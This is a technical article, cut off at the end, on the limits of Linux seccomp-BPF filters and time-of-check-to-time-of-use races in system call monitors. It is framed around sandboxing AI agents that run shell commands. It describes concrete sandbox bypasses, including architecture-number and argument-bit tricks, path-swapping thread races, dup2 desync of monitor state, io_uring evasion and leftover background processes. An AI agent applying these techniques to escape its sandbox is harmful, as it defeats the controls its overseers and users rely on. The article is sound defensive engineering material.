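# Limits of seccomp-BPF argument checking and time-of-check-to-time-of-use races in system call monitoring

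## What happens during a system call, and where can a monitor check it?

Linux programs act on files, other processes and the network through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. A program makes a system call by loading a call number and up to six arguments into processor registers. Without system calls, a program can do little more than compute and change its own memory. The system call interface is therefore an obvious place to confine an untrusted program, and builders of sandboxes (confined environments for such programs) have put checks there since the 1990s.

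Interposition means placing a check between a program's system call and the kernel code that carries it out. Linux has a built-in form called seccomp-BPF. A process installs a small filter program written in the instruction set of the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF). The kernel runs this filter at the entry of each system call the process makes, to allow the call, refuse it or hand it to another process.

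A seccomp-BPF filter works only on numbers in registers, so it cannot check a file path, which does not fit in a register. A more elaborate monitor can read the path, but something may change between its check and the moment the kernel acts. This is called a time-of-check-to-time-of-use (TOCTOU) race.

Both difficulties matter for sandboxes around AI agents. Such an agent is a language model with access to a shell. The model writes a command and the machine runs it, often before anyone has read it. The command may be a mistake, or it may have been influenced by a web page the model has just read. Users state their limits as paths, such as "write only below /work" or "never read my SSH keys". Comparing the command's text with these rules is not enough, because `python build.py` names one file but may open a thousand. Those file accesses appear in the system calls of the running process.

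MIT's *6.1810 2025 Lecture 7* (2025), a set of notes for an operating systems course, gives a close precedent in the Netscape browser, which ran a program called Ghostscript to display PostScript documents. Ghostscript let a document read and write other files and start processes, so a stranger's document could do damage on the reader's machine. A check inside the program's own libraries would not have helped, because the program can overwrite the memory that holds them. The kernel's ordinary permission checks would not have helped much either. They date from time-sharing machines and protect users from one another, so a hostile program running as Alice cannot touch Bob's files but can delete all of Alice's.

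### One call from start to finish

Suppose the agent's command is `echo done > /work/notes.txt`. To open the file for writing, the shell calls the C library function `open`. Since version 2.26, the GNU C library's `open` function has made the system call `openat`. The Linux manual page *seccomp(2)* mentions this because a filter that looks only for the `open` system call would miss the call.

According to Linux manual pages' *open(2)*, `openat` takes a directory, a path, some flags and sometimes a set of permissions for a new file. On x86-64, the call number goes into the register `rax` and the arguments go into `rdi`, `rsi`, `rdx`, `r10`, `r8` and `r9`, in that order. Linux manual pages' *syscall(2)* lists these conventions for about two dozen architectures. The flags are a number and go straight into `rdx`. The path "/work/notes.txt" needs sixteen bytes with its terminating zero, twice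 what a register holds, so `rsi` gets only the address at which the string begins. An assembly example from JMU (James Madison University) also passes both numbers and an address. To print "Hello, world", it loads the output's number, 1, and the length, 13, directly into registers, but it loads only the address of the message.

Watson's *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* calls an argument direct if the register holds its value, such as a flag or a process number, and indirect if the register holds only the address of data in the program's memory. Much of the data relevant to a security policy is indirect, including file paths, socket addresses, lists of group IDs, and the data a program reads and writes.

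With the registers loaded, the call runs as follows.

1. The shell executes the `syscall` instruction, which switches the processor into kernel mode.
2. The kernel's entry code copies the registers into kernel memory.
3. The kernel code for `openat` copies the path from the shell's memory into a buffer of its own.
4. The kernel resolves the path. It starts at the process's root directory, looks up `work`, and looks up `notes.txt` inside that. If it meets a symbolic link, a small file that contains another path, it normally follows the link. The lookup ends at one particular file.
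5. The kernel checks whether the process may open this file for writing.
6. The kernel records the open file and returns a file descriptor in `rax`. If the call fails, `rax` holds a negative error number instead.

A file descriptor is "a small, nonnegative integer", according to the manual that Arch Linux distributes, and it indexes the process's table of open files. When the shell now writes to descriptor 3, say, its `write` call contains no path. A sandbox can therefore check when a program opens a file and leave later reads and writes alone, but it must then also watch the other ways to obtain a descriptor. For example, one process can pass an open file to another through a local socket, and the receiver never calls `openat`.

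Steps 2 and 3 are easy to confuse, and most of the problems arise between them. *Traps and Pitfalls*, Garfinkel's account of building a sandbox called Janus, describes the difference. The kernel copies the registers immediately, and after that another process can alter those values only through debugging interfaces such as ptrace, which let one process stop another and change its memory and registers. But paths and socket addresses stay in the program's memory until the code for that call fetches them, just before use.

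Other threads or processes may be able to change that memory. A thread is one of several streams of execution inside a process, and all threads of a process use the same memory. Separate processes can also share a region of memory that each can change. The system call pauses only the thread that made it, so another thread can keep running, on a second processor core if there is one, and may overwrite the sixteen bytes of the path. If it does so before the kernel copies the path in step 3, the kernel opens whatever path it finds. Later changes don't affect the call because the kernel already has its copy.

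### Four places for a check

The earliest place to check is the seccomp filter, which runs after the kernel has copied the registers and before it fetches the path. The filter's only input is a short record of the call number, a code for the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call, and the six arguments as numbers. For the `openat` call above, it can test the flags, so it can refuse every attempt to open a file for writing. It cannot restrict writing to files inside `/work`, because it receives only the path's memory address, such as 0x55d0c3a1f2b0. No other thread can change a direct argument between the filter's check and the kernel's use of it, since both use the copy the kernel made at entry.

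A user-space monitor checks the call at almost the same moment, but it is an ordinary process and can take longer to decide. This process is called the supervisor, and the program it monitors is the target. In Janus, for example, when a confined program calls `open("foo")`, a hook in the kernel intercepts the call, puts the program to sleep and notifies the Janus process. Janus fetches the details, compares them with a policy file and answers, and the call either resumes or fails with an error. On current Linux, a seccomp filter can intercept the call and either forward it to a supervisor or have the kernel notify a ptrace tracer before executing it. A supervisor with access to the target's memory can follow the address in `rsi` and read "/work/notes.txt". It can also keep a log or ask a human to decide. According to the MIT notes, such a process is also easier to develop and configure than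 kernel code, and bugs in it do less harm.

After making its decision, the supervisor may send a continue response, which causes the kernel to execute the target's own system call, according to the manual page distributed by Arch Linux. The kernel then resumes where it stopped and fetches the path from the target's memory itself. This leaves the check vulnerable, because the supervisor and the kernel read the same sixteen bytes of memory at different times. The case fits Garfinkel's outline of a TOCTOU race, in which the monitor approves an operation that depends on shared state, the state changes, and the operating system then grants an access other than the one the monitor approved.

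The LSM hook comes later, once the kernel has resolved the path. LSM (Linux Security Modules) is a framework that lets security extensions such as SELinux run their own checks at many points inside the kernel. A hook here checks the file that the kernel has found, so a later change to the path string makes no difference. Landlock, which lets an unprivileged process restrict its own access to files, also works at this level. Watson recommends building checks into the kernel in this way because they can then run while the kernel holds a lock on the object, so that nothing relevant changes until the operation is over. He does not claim that this eliminates the problem, and the frameworks differ in how closely they tie a check to the kernel's locks. For example, kauth in NetBSD and Mac OS X lets a check consult a user process, and the kernel cannot keep all its locks while it waits for an answer.

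The last place to check is outside the target's call, in a broker, a separate process that opens files for the target. The target has no permission to open anything by path, so it sends the broker a request. The broker checks the path, makes the `openat` call itself and passes back the open descriptor. This is called on-behalf execution, and it removes the double reading because the broker checks and uses its own copy of the path, which the target's threads cannot access. Watson cites two systems of this design, Garfinkel's Ostia and Mark Seaborn's Plash. In both, the target needs the monitor to open a file, but then reads and writes directly through the descriptor. The broker must resolve paths carefully, because the target may be able to rearrange the directories along them.

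### The reference monitor

Security engineers had a standard for this kind of check long before Linux existed. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. The adversary he had in mind was a legitimate user who writes programs to seize control of the machine, and a sandbox for unreviewed code faces much the same threat. His answer was the reference monitor, the idea that something validates every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what that program's user may do. For the hardware and software that implement the idea, Anderson set three requirements:

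- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that the adversary can alter is worth nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs run without the check, those programs become part of the security machinery and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

Anderson applied the requirements to the Honeywell 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But the operating system switched that protection off while it did input and output for the user, so the check did not always run. If GCOS III itself is treated as the check, then the check was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, and nobody could verify it.

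Seccomp filters meet this standard fairly well. Child processes inherit the filter, and it stays in force when a process starts a new program, so the target cannot escape it by launching another program. A filter can have at most 4,096 instructions. But the kernel that runs it is far larger than GCOS III was, and all four checking points rely on that kernel.

Monitors that read paths have a less obvious defect. Watson studies the system call wrapper, a layer of code that hooks the kernel's system call entry and inspects or rewrites arguments before the real call runs. Wrappers appear to meet all of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. They run inside the kernel's protection and intercept every system call, and they are compact and leave the rest of the kernel unchanged. A diagram with processes above, resources below and the wrapper between them looks just like a reference monitor.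 The flaw is that the diagram leaves out time, or has "No time axis in neat picture", as Watson (2014) puts it in *Concurrency and security*, a Cambridge lecture.

The wrapper runs before the kernel code and cannot control what happens in between. The bytes of the path may change in that interval, which is an argument race. In a semantic race, the bytes stay the same, but a directory or symbolic link along the path changes so that the path leads to a different file. Either race violates Anderson's second requirement, that every reference to data be checked, because the wrapper runs on the call but never checks the reference that the kernel finally carries out. Watson exploited such gaps in three wrapper systems of the time.

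## What can a seccomp filter see, and what can it remember?

A seccomp filter bases its decision about each system call on a 64-byte record. The kernel fills in this record when the call arrives, and the filter can read it but not change it. The Linux manual pages define the record, `struct seccomp_data`, as follows.

| Field | Bytes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| `nr` | 0–3 | the system call number, such as 257 for `openat` on x86-64 |
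| `arch` | 4–7 | a code for the processor architecture and its calling convention |
| `instruction_pointer` | 8–15 | the address of the machine instruction that made the call |
| `args[0]` to `args[5]` | 16–63 | the six argument registers, eight bytes each |

A policy might also depend on the user, the current directory or the file behind a descriptor, but the record contains none of these. A function in *linux/kernel/seccomp.c*, the Linux source file that implements seccomp, fills the record by copying registers, including all six argument registers for every call. If a call has only three arguments, the last three fields hold whatever the program left in those registers.

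A filter can easily misread a system call number, because the number's meaning depends on the calling convention. A 64-bit x86 kernel can usually run 32-bit programs too, and their system calls are numbered differently. `execve`, which starts a program, is number 59 in 64-bit code and 11 in 32-bit code. In 64-bit code, 11 is `munmap`, which releases memory. If a filter refuses 59, allows 11 and ignores `arch`, a program can switch to the 32-bit convention and call `execve` as number 11. *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes a missing `arch` check as the biggest pitfall. Checking `arch` is not enough on x86-64, because a third convention, x32, has the same `arch` code as 64-bit code and is distinguished only by one bit of the call number. A list of refused numbers must therefore include the x32 forms, or a program can use x32 to make the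 refused calls.

A program can also bypass a filter by using argument bits that the kernel ignores. `socket`, which creates a network socket, takes the address family as a 32-bit integer, and 2 means IPv4. The kernel ignores the upper half of the 64-bit register, but the filter receives all of it. If a filter refuses `socket` only when the full 64-bit argument equals 2, a program can pass 0x100000002 instead. The filter allows the call because the values differ, and the kernel then drops the upper half and creates an IPv4 socket. An allow-list, which refuses any value not on it, would refuse this call. The manual recommends allow-lists for this reason, and because a deny-list needs an update whenever Linux gains a dangerous call or flag.

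The instruction address is weak evidence of which code initiated a system call. A filter could accept calls only from the part of memory that holds the C library. The manual suggests also restricting `mmap` and `mprotect` in that case, since a program can use them to rearrange its memory. But hostile code inside the process can load the registers itself and then jump to the library's own `syscall` instruction.

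### From the record to a verdict

The filter is a program in classic BPF, an instruction set designed in the early 1990s to select network packets. Classic BPF has an accumulator (its main working register), an index register and sixteen scratch cells of four bytes each. A seccomp filter can load four-byte words from the record, calculate with them, compare them, jump forward and return a verdict. Comparing a whole eight-byte argument therefore takes two loads.

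When a process installs a filter, the kernel checks each instruction and rejects the filter if any instruction is not on a fixed list or loads from beyond the end of the record. No instruction on the list can load from an arbitrary memory address, so a filter that has a path's address in its accumulator still cannot read the path. Jumps only go forward, so the filter cannot loop and always finishes.

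The verdict is a 32-bit number. Its upper half selects one of eight actions, and its lower half carries a small piece of data, such as an error number. The manual and the kernel documentation list the actions in the same order of precedence, highest first:

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| `KILL_PROCESS` | The kernel ends the whole process without executing the call. |
| `KILL_THREAD` | The kernel ends only the calling thread, which may leave the rest of the process in a broken state. |
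| `TRAP` | The kernel skips the call and sends the thread a signal, which the program can handle. |
| `ERRNO` | The kernel skips the call and returns the filter's error number. |
| `USER_NOTIF` | The kernel forwards the call to a supervisor. Without one, the call fails with `ENOSYS`, "no such system call". |
| `TRACE` | The kernel notifies a ptrace tracer. Without one, the call fails with `ENOSYS`. |
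| `LOG` | The kernel logs the call and executes it. |
| `ALLOW` | The kernel executes the call. |

If a filter returns an action the kernel does not know, current kernels kill the process.

If a filter returns `ERRNO` with an error number of 0, the kernel skips the system call but the program receives 0, which for many calls means success. A malicious user could exploit this by installing a filter that fakes success for `setuid` and then starting a privileged program. When that program tried to drop its privileges, the call would appear to succeed, and the program would keep running with full rights. Linux therefore lets an unprivileged process install a filter only after it has set `no_new_privs`, a permanent flag that stops it and its children from gaining privileges by starting such programs.

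A process can have several filters. For each call, the kernel runs them from newest to oldest and applies the returned action with the highest precedence. If two filters return the same action, the kernel uses the data from the newer one. For example, if a container manager installs a filter that allows `socket` and a program inside the container adds one that refuses it with an error, the call fails. If the manager's filter refuses `socket`, no filter the program adds can make the kernel execute it.

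An extra filter can still weaken a sandbox, because forwarding a call to a supervisor takes precedence over notifying a ptrace tracer. Suppose a ptrace monitor relies on a filter that returns `TRACE` for `openat`. The target could install another filter that returns `USER_NOTIF` for the same call, with an accomplice as its supervisor. The accomplice sends a continue response, and in the kernel's code the call then executes without notifying the monitor. The monitor can prevent this by refusing `seccomp` calls that set the flag for a supervisor connection. The flag is passed in a register, so a filter can check it.

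A tracer can change the system call number before letting the call go on, and so could turn a permitted call into a forbidden one. According to the kernel documentation, the kernel does not run the filters again afterwards, but according to the manual, this is true only of kernels before Linux 4.8. The documentation appears to be out of date, since in the source code the kernel reloads the registers and runs the filters a second time.

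### A rule for `openat`

Suppose a sandbox should let programs read files but never write them. For `openat`, the flags are in `args[2]`. A filter could begin like this:

```
if arch is not x86-64:              kill the process
if nr > 0x3fffffff:                 kill the process    # x32 calls

if nr is openat:
    if args[2] contains any of O_WRONLY, O_RDWR, O_CREAT, O_TRUNC:
                                    fail with EACCES
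    otherwise:                      allow

if nr is openat2:                   fail with ENOSYS
if nr is another permitted call:    allow
otherwise:                          fail with ENOSYS
```

`O_WRONLY` and `O_RDWR` request write access. The test also includes `O_CREAT` and `O_TRUNC` because a program can create a file, or empty an existing one, while requesting only read access. The list of permitted calls must exclude `truncate`, `rename` and `unlink`, which change the file system without opening anything.

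With a careful list, the filter stops programs from opening files for writing, but it does so everywhere. The shell can no longer run `make > /dev/null`, because the redirection opens `/dev/null` for writing, and a coding agent cannot save its files in `/work`.

The rule fails for reading too. Imagine a program that writes "/work/a" into a buffer and calls `openat` to read that file. It then writes "/etc/shadow", the file with the system's password hashes, into the same buffer and runs the same instruction again:

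| Field | Reading `/work/a` | Reading `/etc/shadow` |
|---|---|---|
| `nr` | 257 | 257 |
| `arch` | x86-64 | x86-64 |
| `instruction_pointer` | 0x7f3a1c914b2e | 0x7f3a1c914b2e |
| `args[0]`, starting directory | current directory | current directory |
| `args[1]`, path | 0x55d0c3a1f2b0 | 0x55d0c3a1f2b0 |
| `args[2]`, flags | read only | read only |

If the program also leaves the unused registers unchanged, all 64 bytes of the two records are identical, so any filter must return the same result for both calls.

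A cooperating program could partly get around this by placing its permitted paths in read-only memory and installing a filter that accepts only those addresses, along with rules that prevent it from changing that memory later. This works only if the program knows its paths in advance, and a shell that runs whatever command a model writes doesn't know them.

### Calls that keep more behind a pointer

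`openat2` is a newer version of `openat`. Its designers wanted to be able to add options later, so the program puts the flags into a structure in memory and passes the structure's address and size. Edge (2020), in *Seccomp and deep argument inspection*, describes this as a deliberate pattern in recent system calls, which `clone3` also follows. The flags are therefore missing from the filter's record, and a filter cannot tell whether an `openat2` call would open a file for reading or writing.

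The table compares these two calls with their predecessors and with some others that a sandbox would want to control.

| Call | In registers | Behind a pointer |
|---|---|---|
| `openat` | starting directory, flags, permissions for a new file | path |
| `openat2` | starting directory, size of the structure | path, flags, permissions, limits on following the path |
| `clone` | flags | some bookkeeping data |
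| `clone3` | size of the structure | flags and all other options |
| `socket` | address family, socket type, protocol | nothing |
| `connect` | socket descriptor, length of the address | address family, IP address and port, or the path of a local socket |
| `execve` | nothing | program path, its arguments, its environment |

`clone` creates both threads and processes, depending on its flags, so a filter that checks the flags can let a program start threads but not new processes. A filter can't do this with `clone3` because it can't check that call's flags, which caused trouble when the GNU C library began to use `clone3` wherever the kernel offered it. The machine emulator QEMU had a filter that depended on the flags of `clone`. Berrangé's change to QEMU, *seccomp*, makes the filter refuse every `clone3` call with `ENOSYS`, the error returned by a kernel too old to have `clone3`. The C library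 then falls back to `clone`, whose flags the filter can check.

Systemd, the service manager of most Linux distributions, had the same problem with `openat2`. One of its filters prevents services from creating set-user-ID files, which run with their owner's rights. Poettering (2020), in *seccomp*, made that filter block `openat2` entirely. He considered this reasonable for the time being because the call was very new and programs needed a fallback for older kernels anyway.

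If a filter refuses a call with `EPERM` ("operation not permitted"), the C library will often report the failure to the program instead of trying an older call. With `ENOSYS`, the library is more likely to try the older call. Container systems that refused unknown calls with `EPERM` ran into this problem when new C libraries arrived. A Red Hat Bugzilla entry reports that the container tool Podman could not run Fedora 35 images because of `clone3`. It links to a change that made systemd's own container tool return `ENOSYS` for unknown calls.

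Such fallbacks are a temporary workaround. Berrangé notes that a future architecture might offer only `clone3`, leaving nothing to fall back to. Refusing `openat2` also weakens security, because programs inside the sandbox can no longer use it to limit how the kernel follows a path, for example by forbidding symbolic links.

`connect` and `execve` have no older version that passes the important data in registers. A filter can allow or refuse `connect`, but it cannot allow connections only to a local test server. It can use the length of the address to determine little more than whether the address is probably IPv4 or IPv6. Cook (2019), in *[TECH TOPIC] seccomp*, a message to other kernel developers, names checks on paths and network addresses as the two kinds of argument check that people request most often.

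`execve` is even harder to filter because all three of its arguments are addresses, so a filter cannot allow `git` and refuse `curl`. It cannot easily forbid new programs altogether either, because a launcher needs `execve` to start the program it wants to confine. In an example in the manual, a program installs a filter that refuses `execve`, then tries to start `whoami` and fails. A launcher must therefore leave `execve` open, unless the confined program installs the stricter filter itself once it is running.

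### What filters do well

Filters work best when the policy can ignore the data behind pointers. *Seccomp*, a set of course slides (Kerrisk, 2025), lists Chrome, Firefox, OpenSSH, Docker and Flatpak among the programs that use filters. Much of the benefit comes from refusing entire calls. For example, a build command doesn't need to mount file systems or load kernel modules. Refusing calls also keeps a hostile program from directly reaching the kernel code behind them, some of which will have bugs. The kernel documentation gives this reduction in exposed kernel code as the purpose of seccomp. It states that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox", only a tool for people who build one.

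A filter can apply finer rules to arguments passed directly in registers. `socket` takes its address family this way, so a filter can allow local sockets, which connect processes on the same machine, and refuse IPv4 and IPv6 sockets. For many agent commands this is more useful than a check on `connect`, because a program needs an internet socket before it can connect to the internet. But the rule only controls the creation of sockets, so it doesn't stop the target from using an internet socket that it inherits from the process that started it or receives from another process through a local socket. The rule also depends on the calling convention. 32-bit x86 programs can create sockets through `socketcall`, which handles many network operations and takes the choice of operation in a register but that operation's arguments in memory. A filter can therefore distinguish creating a socket from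 connecting one, but it cannot read the address family.

A filter can check flags and sizes in much the same way. It can test the protection flags of `mmap` and `mprotect` and refuse any single call that asks for memory that is both writable and executable. It can also refuse a request with a very large size.

Some operations never reach the filter as separate system calls. Programs can often read the clock without entering the kernel, using code that the kernel places in each process, and a filter has no effect on that. The `io_uring` interface is a more serious problem because it lets a program write a batch of requests into memory it shares with the kernel. According to Edge, the security researcher Jann Horn warned in 2020 that these requests increasingly covered operations such as `openat2` and `connect`. The filter sees the few system calls that set up and run the queue, but it can't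 see the requests in shared memory. A filter that refuses `openat` and `socket` but allows `io_uring` may therefore leave both operations available. Refusing the `io_uring` calls prevents this, but programs that depend on them will stop working or run more slowly.

Allow-lists are hard to write because nobody knows exactly which calls a large program will make. For example, the C library's `fork` uses `clone`, and such details change between library versions, as they did for `open`. According to the manual, filters can introduce bugs that testing misses because they appear only in rarely used parts of a program. The `LOG` action helps somewhat by letting a developer collect the calls a program makes before setting the filter to refuse unlisted ones. But an agent may run a different compiler or package manager tomorrow, so a list built from today's commands will probably be too short.

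### Nothing carries over between calls

Many useful rules concern a sequence of system calls rather than a single call. To enforce them, a filter would need memory of earlier calls, but its sixteen scratch cells do not keep their values between runs of the filter.

When a seccomp filter is installed, the kernel follows every branch of the program and rejects it if any branch can read a memory cell that it has not written first. A filter therefore cannot leave a value in a cell for its next run. Dumazet added this check in *filter* for the BPF programs that select network packets. The kernel saved time by not clearing the cells before each packet, but a program that read a cell before writing to it could then pick up stale kernel data, and the check was meant to prevent such leaks. *eBPF verifier*, in the Linux kernel documentation, still describes such a check for classic BPF, and seccomp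 filters pass through the classic-BPF checker before seccomp applies its own restrictions.

The verdict is therefore a fixed function of the record:

verdict = f(`nr`, `arch`, `instruction_pointer`, `args[0]`, …, `args[5]`)

A filter's decision can't depend on earlier calls, so the kernel can safely save time by skipping the filters for some calls. When a process installs a filter, the kernel works out which call numbers the filter allows regardless of their arguments. If every installed filter allows a call number regardless of its arguments, the kernel executes the call without running the filters.

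The rule "no network after reading a secret" allows a program to open an internet socket before it reads the secret but not after. The program makes the same `socket` call in both cases, and the records the filter receives can be identical, so the filter must either allow both calls or refuse both. Refusing both forbids the network from the start, which is stricter than the user asked for and may break the agent's legitimate downloads.

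Quotas fail for a similar reason. A filter can limit the size of one `write` call because the size is a direct argument, but it cannot limit a program to 100 megabytes in total because it has nowhere to keep the sum. A program could write a large file in small pieces, each of which passes. The kernel keeps some totals itself, so a sandbox can cap processor time, for example, with the kernel's resource limits, which are separate from the filter.

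A filter also cannot check how a file descriptor was opened. Suppose a policy allows certain device operations through `ioctl`, a catch-all call for controlling devices and files, but only on descriptors that the program opened read-only. The filter receives the descriptor's number, say 5, and the code of the requested operation. The access mode was in the flags of an earlier `openat` call, which the filter has no record of, and is now in the kernel's table of open files, which the filter cannot read. This does no harm for ordinary writes, because the kernel itself refuses to write through a read-only descriptor, but it matters when a policy is meant to be stricter than the kernel.

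### Adding a stricter filter later

A program can partly make up for this by adding stricter filters as it runs. Suppose it has to download a public data set and then process private records. It starts under a filter that allows `socket`. After the download, it closes its connections, installs a second filter that refuses `socket`, and only then opens the private records. The kernel now runs both filters. The second filter's refusal takes precedence over the first filter's permission, and no later filter can undo it.

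Installing a second filter partway through a run gives the program something like "no network after reading a secret", in a fixed order that the programmer chose. The filters still have no memory of what happened. The approach works because the program tracks which stage it has reached and can be trusted to install the second filter at the right time.

This can go wrong in several ways. The first filter must allow `seccomp` or `prctl`, the calls that install filters. A new filter normally applies only to the thread that installs it, so another thread could still open a socket unless the program asks the kernel to apply the filter to all threads. That request fails if another thread has meanwhile added its own filter. Connections already open also keep working, because the program can use them through ordinary `read` and `write` calls. Processes the program started earlier keep their existing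 filters.

The number of stages is also limited, although few programs will reach the limit. The filters on a thread may have at most 32,768 instructions in total, and the kernel counts four extra instructions for each existing filter when it checks a new one, so at most seven filters of the maximum length fit.

For an agent sandbox, the main difficulty is that the command itself is untrusted, so the sandbox cannot rely on a model's shell script to install a stricter filter just before it reads a key. The software that runs the agent can add the filter between commands instead. After a command has had access to something private, the software starts all later commands under an additional filter that blocks network sockets. It must first make sure that the earlier command left no background process running, because such a process would still have network access, and a later command could pass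 it the secret through a file.

Garfinkel describes this kind of cooperation in his account of Janus. One confined process may be able to read sensitive data but have no network access, while another has network access but cannot read the data. If both can reach the same local sockets, the first can pass the second an open descriptor or the data itself. The data can then leave the machine even though each process obeys its own policy. A rule about history therefore has to cover every process that can exchange data with the one that read the sensitive data.

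### When a monitor keeps its own record

A supervisor in user space can store as much state as it needs. It could record every file that the target opens and deny network access once the target has opened a secret one. It could also add up the bytes written. But its records are a copy of kernel state, and the copy may become wrong.

Janus had this fault. In Garfinkel's example, a web server may bind TCP sockets to port 80, which means claiming the port for itself. It may create and use UDP sockets, for instance to look up domain names, but it may not bind them. `bind` takes a socket's descriptor number and an address, so Janus had to know whether the number referred to a TCP or a UDP socket. Whenever the target created a socket, Janus recorded the protocol so that it could look it up later.

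A hostile program could defeat this with `dup2`, which makes one descriptor number refer to the same open file or socket as another:

| Target's call | Janus's note about 7 | What 7 is in the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| `socket` for UDP, returns 6 | none | unused |
| `socket` for TCP, returns 7 | TCP | TCP |
| `close(7)` | TCP | unused |
| `dup2(6, 7)` | TCP | UDP |
| `bind(7, port 80)` | TCP, so Janus allows it | UDP |

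The program gets a UDP socket bound to port 80, which the policy forbids. This doesn't require good timing or a second thread. The programmers had not considered `dup2` when they wrote the record-keeping code.

Janus's developers could have added handling for `dup2`, and then for `dup` and `fcntl`, which can also duplicate descriptors. Garfinkel preferred to have Janus query the kernel about the socket at the time of the `bind` call. The people who made the original mistake had long experience with Unix, and several others had reviewed the code without noticing it. It was found only during a rewrite some years later. Garfinkel concludes that a monitor should not keep copies of the kernel's state, and that its decisions should depend on as little state as possible.

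That advice is easy to follow for a socket's protocol, because the kernel stores the protocol and can report it. It is harder to follow for a rule such as "no network after reading a secret". Linux does not normally keep a list of every file a process has ever read, so a supervisor has to keep one itself. The supervisor must also account for every way the target can obtain the data, including through descriptors passed by other processes or through a child process that reads the file for it.

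The kernel's answer about a descriptor can also be out of date by the time the system call runs. Threads of the same process normally share their descriptor table. If one thread has called `bind(7)` and is waiting for the monitor's decision, another may be able to call `dup2(6, 7)` after the monitor has looked up socket 7 and before the kernel binds it. The kernel would then bind a different socket from the one the monitor checked, even though the argument is still 7.

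## Why does seccomp not read the memory behind a pointer?

The kernel could easily fetch a path for a filter, since it can read any program's memory and the code for `openat` copies the path a moment later anyway. In his slides *seccomp update* (2016), Kees Cook, who maintains seccomp, explained that seccomp must not do this because the check would race with the system call's own reading of the memory, and because reading everything twice would be slow. The race is the stronger reason, because it would make the check unreliable even if the check were fast.

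### Two copies of one path

Suppose that seccomp did read paths, and that a filter allowed `openat` only for files below `/work`. A hostile program could still get past it:

1. The filter runs as soon as the call arrives, before the code for `openat` has copied the path from the program's memory.
2. Seccomp would therefore have to make its own, earlier copy for the filter. Call this copy A, and the one that `openat` makes copy B.
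3. Until the kernel makes copy B, another thread can overwrite the path. Copy A may contain "/work/a" and copy B "/etc/shadow".
4. The filter judges copy A, but the kernel opens the file that copy B names.

When the filter allows a call, we therefore can't tell which file the kernel will open. A refusal is still reliable, because the kernel stops before it makes copy B. But this helps little, because a hostile program controls the contents of copy A and will make them harmless so the filter allows the call.

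Kernel developers have proposed three ways to prevent this race since 2016. The kernel could run the check after `openat` has copied the path, make a single copy and use it for both the check and the call, or stop the program from changing the bytes between the check and the copy.

### Making one copy serve twice

Andy Lutomirski, another kernel developer, sketched the single copy in a 2019 exchange with Cook. A system call that supported it would work like this:

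```
copy the structure from the program's memory into kbuf
run the filter on kbuf
carry out the call using kbuf
```

After the first line, the kernel never reads this structure from the program's memory again, so later changes there have no effect. This also adds no second read, because the call would have made this copy anyway.

Copying the memory behind pointers so that seccomp can check it is difficult because there are many system calls and their arguments vary. For each call, the kernel must determine which registers hold addresses and how much to copy from each. It copies a path up to the terminating zero, but the size of the structure passed to `openat2` is in another register. `execve` takes lists of addresses that each point to a string, and some calls take linked lists of no fixed length. The code for every call must then use the saved copy instead of reading the original memory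 again.

In *Deep Argument Inspection*, Cook and Brauner (2019) considered having each system call declare its argument types, so that common code could copy the arguments. Developers could convert the calls a few at a time. But the kernel might waste time reading data it didn't need. If the common code also looked up files, the time it took might reveal whether a file exists, although Cook and Brauner say programs can probably find this out already.

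It is also unclear when the filter should run. Lutomirski first thought that the kernel could postpone the whole filter until it had the data. A month later he considered this too problematic, because reading the program's memory can fail and the filter can send a signal or notify a ptrace tracer, which may change the call. He preferred instead to leave the ordinary filter where it is and run a separate program on the copied data afterwards.

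Even a perfect single copy of the path string would not make a path rule safe, because another process could still rename a directory or file along the approved path. This is the semantic race, which Cook and Brauner list as a new race that early copying could introduce. To prevent it, the kernel would have to keep the file it found as well as the string, and it already passes that file to the LSM hooks.

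### Checking at the LSM hooks

In March 2016, Mickaël Salaün posted patches that let a seccomp filter check file paths. He wanted ordinary programs to be able to build a full sandbox on Linux, as they could on OpenBSD and macOS. With the patches, seccomp looked up the path, the system call looked it up again, and an LSM hook compared the two results to catch any change in between.

Cook (2016) replied the next day that he was suspicious of this comparison and would "rather there be no race at all". In his full review a month later, he accepted one bug fix from the series and rejected the rest. The patches looked up every path twice, although the kernel already passes its own lookup result to the LSM hooks. They also offered only fixed comparisons with known paths, so a filter still could not examine an argument byte by byte. Cook concluded that the whole check belonged in the hooks. He also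 found an information leak. The patches stored lookup results in a way that let users test whether a file existed, regardless of their permissions.

Cook described two ways forward in his review. The first was to rewrite the entry code of all system calls around a common parser, with both the filter and the call using the parser's copies. He could not imagine doing this without slowing ordinary calls. The second was to use the existing LSM hooks with a policy that the program loads in advance. Salaün's later work took the second approach and became Landlock.

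Cook had another reason to favour the hooks, unrelated to timing. A program can reach a file through many system calls, and someone writing a filter may forget some. Cook (2019) gave the example of a rule that refuses `open` for `/etc/foo` but does not mention `openat`, so the program can use `openat` instead. Cook called this "a dumb exposure". The hooks run where the kernel handles the file itself, so a policy there can cover every route to `/etc/foo`. The policy still has to cover several operations, because the kernel has separate hooks for opening and renaming, for example, but it does not need a new rule each time Linux gains another call for opening files.

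There are also good arguments against using the hooks. Cook feared that they were too deep inside the kernel for programmers who don't work on it to understand. Code at an LSM hook can't determine whether the program called `open` or `access`, and it can only accept or reject the operation, while a seccomp filter can also send a signal or consult a supervisor. Cook and Brauner point out that offering these options at a hook might require the kernel to restart the call, which would copy the memory again and bring back the race.

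The LSM hooks also run only after the kernel has processed the arguments, so an attacker can still reach any bugs in that code. Cook accepted this in 2016 because a check before the call would need very similar code. The LSM developers also objected to letting users attach their own programs to the hooks. In LWN's *Comments on "Deep argument inspection for seccomp"* (2019), the kernel developer Aleksa Sarai explains that they can redesign the hooks freely as long as only kernel code uses them. If users' programs were attached, every redesign might break them.

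Christian Brauner, who works on containers, wanted the feature in seccomp itself. In 2019, nobody knew whether Landlock would enter the kernel, and many programs already relied on seccomp without a full LSM. He and Cook led a session on the question at that year's Linux Plumbers Conference, a meeting of kernel developers. According to LWN's report, *Deep argument inspection for seccomp* (2019), the discussion was lively but reached no conclusion.

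### The smaller plan of 2020

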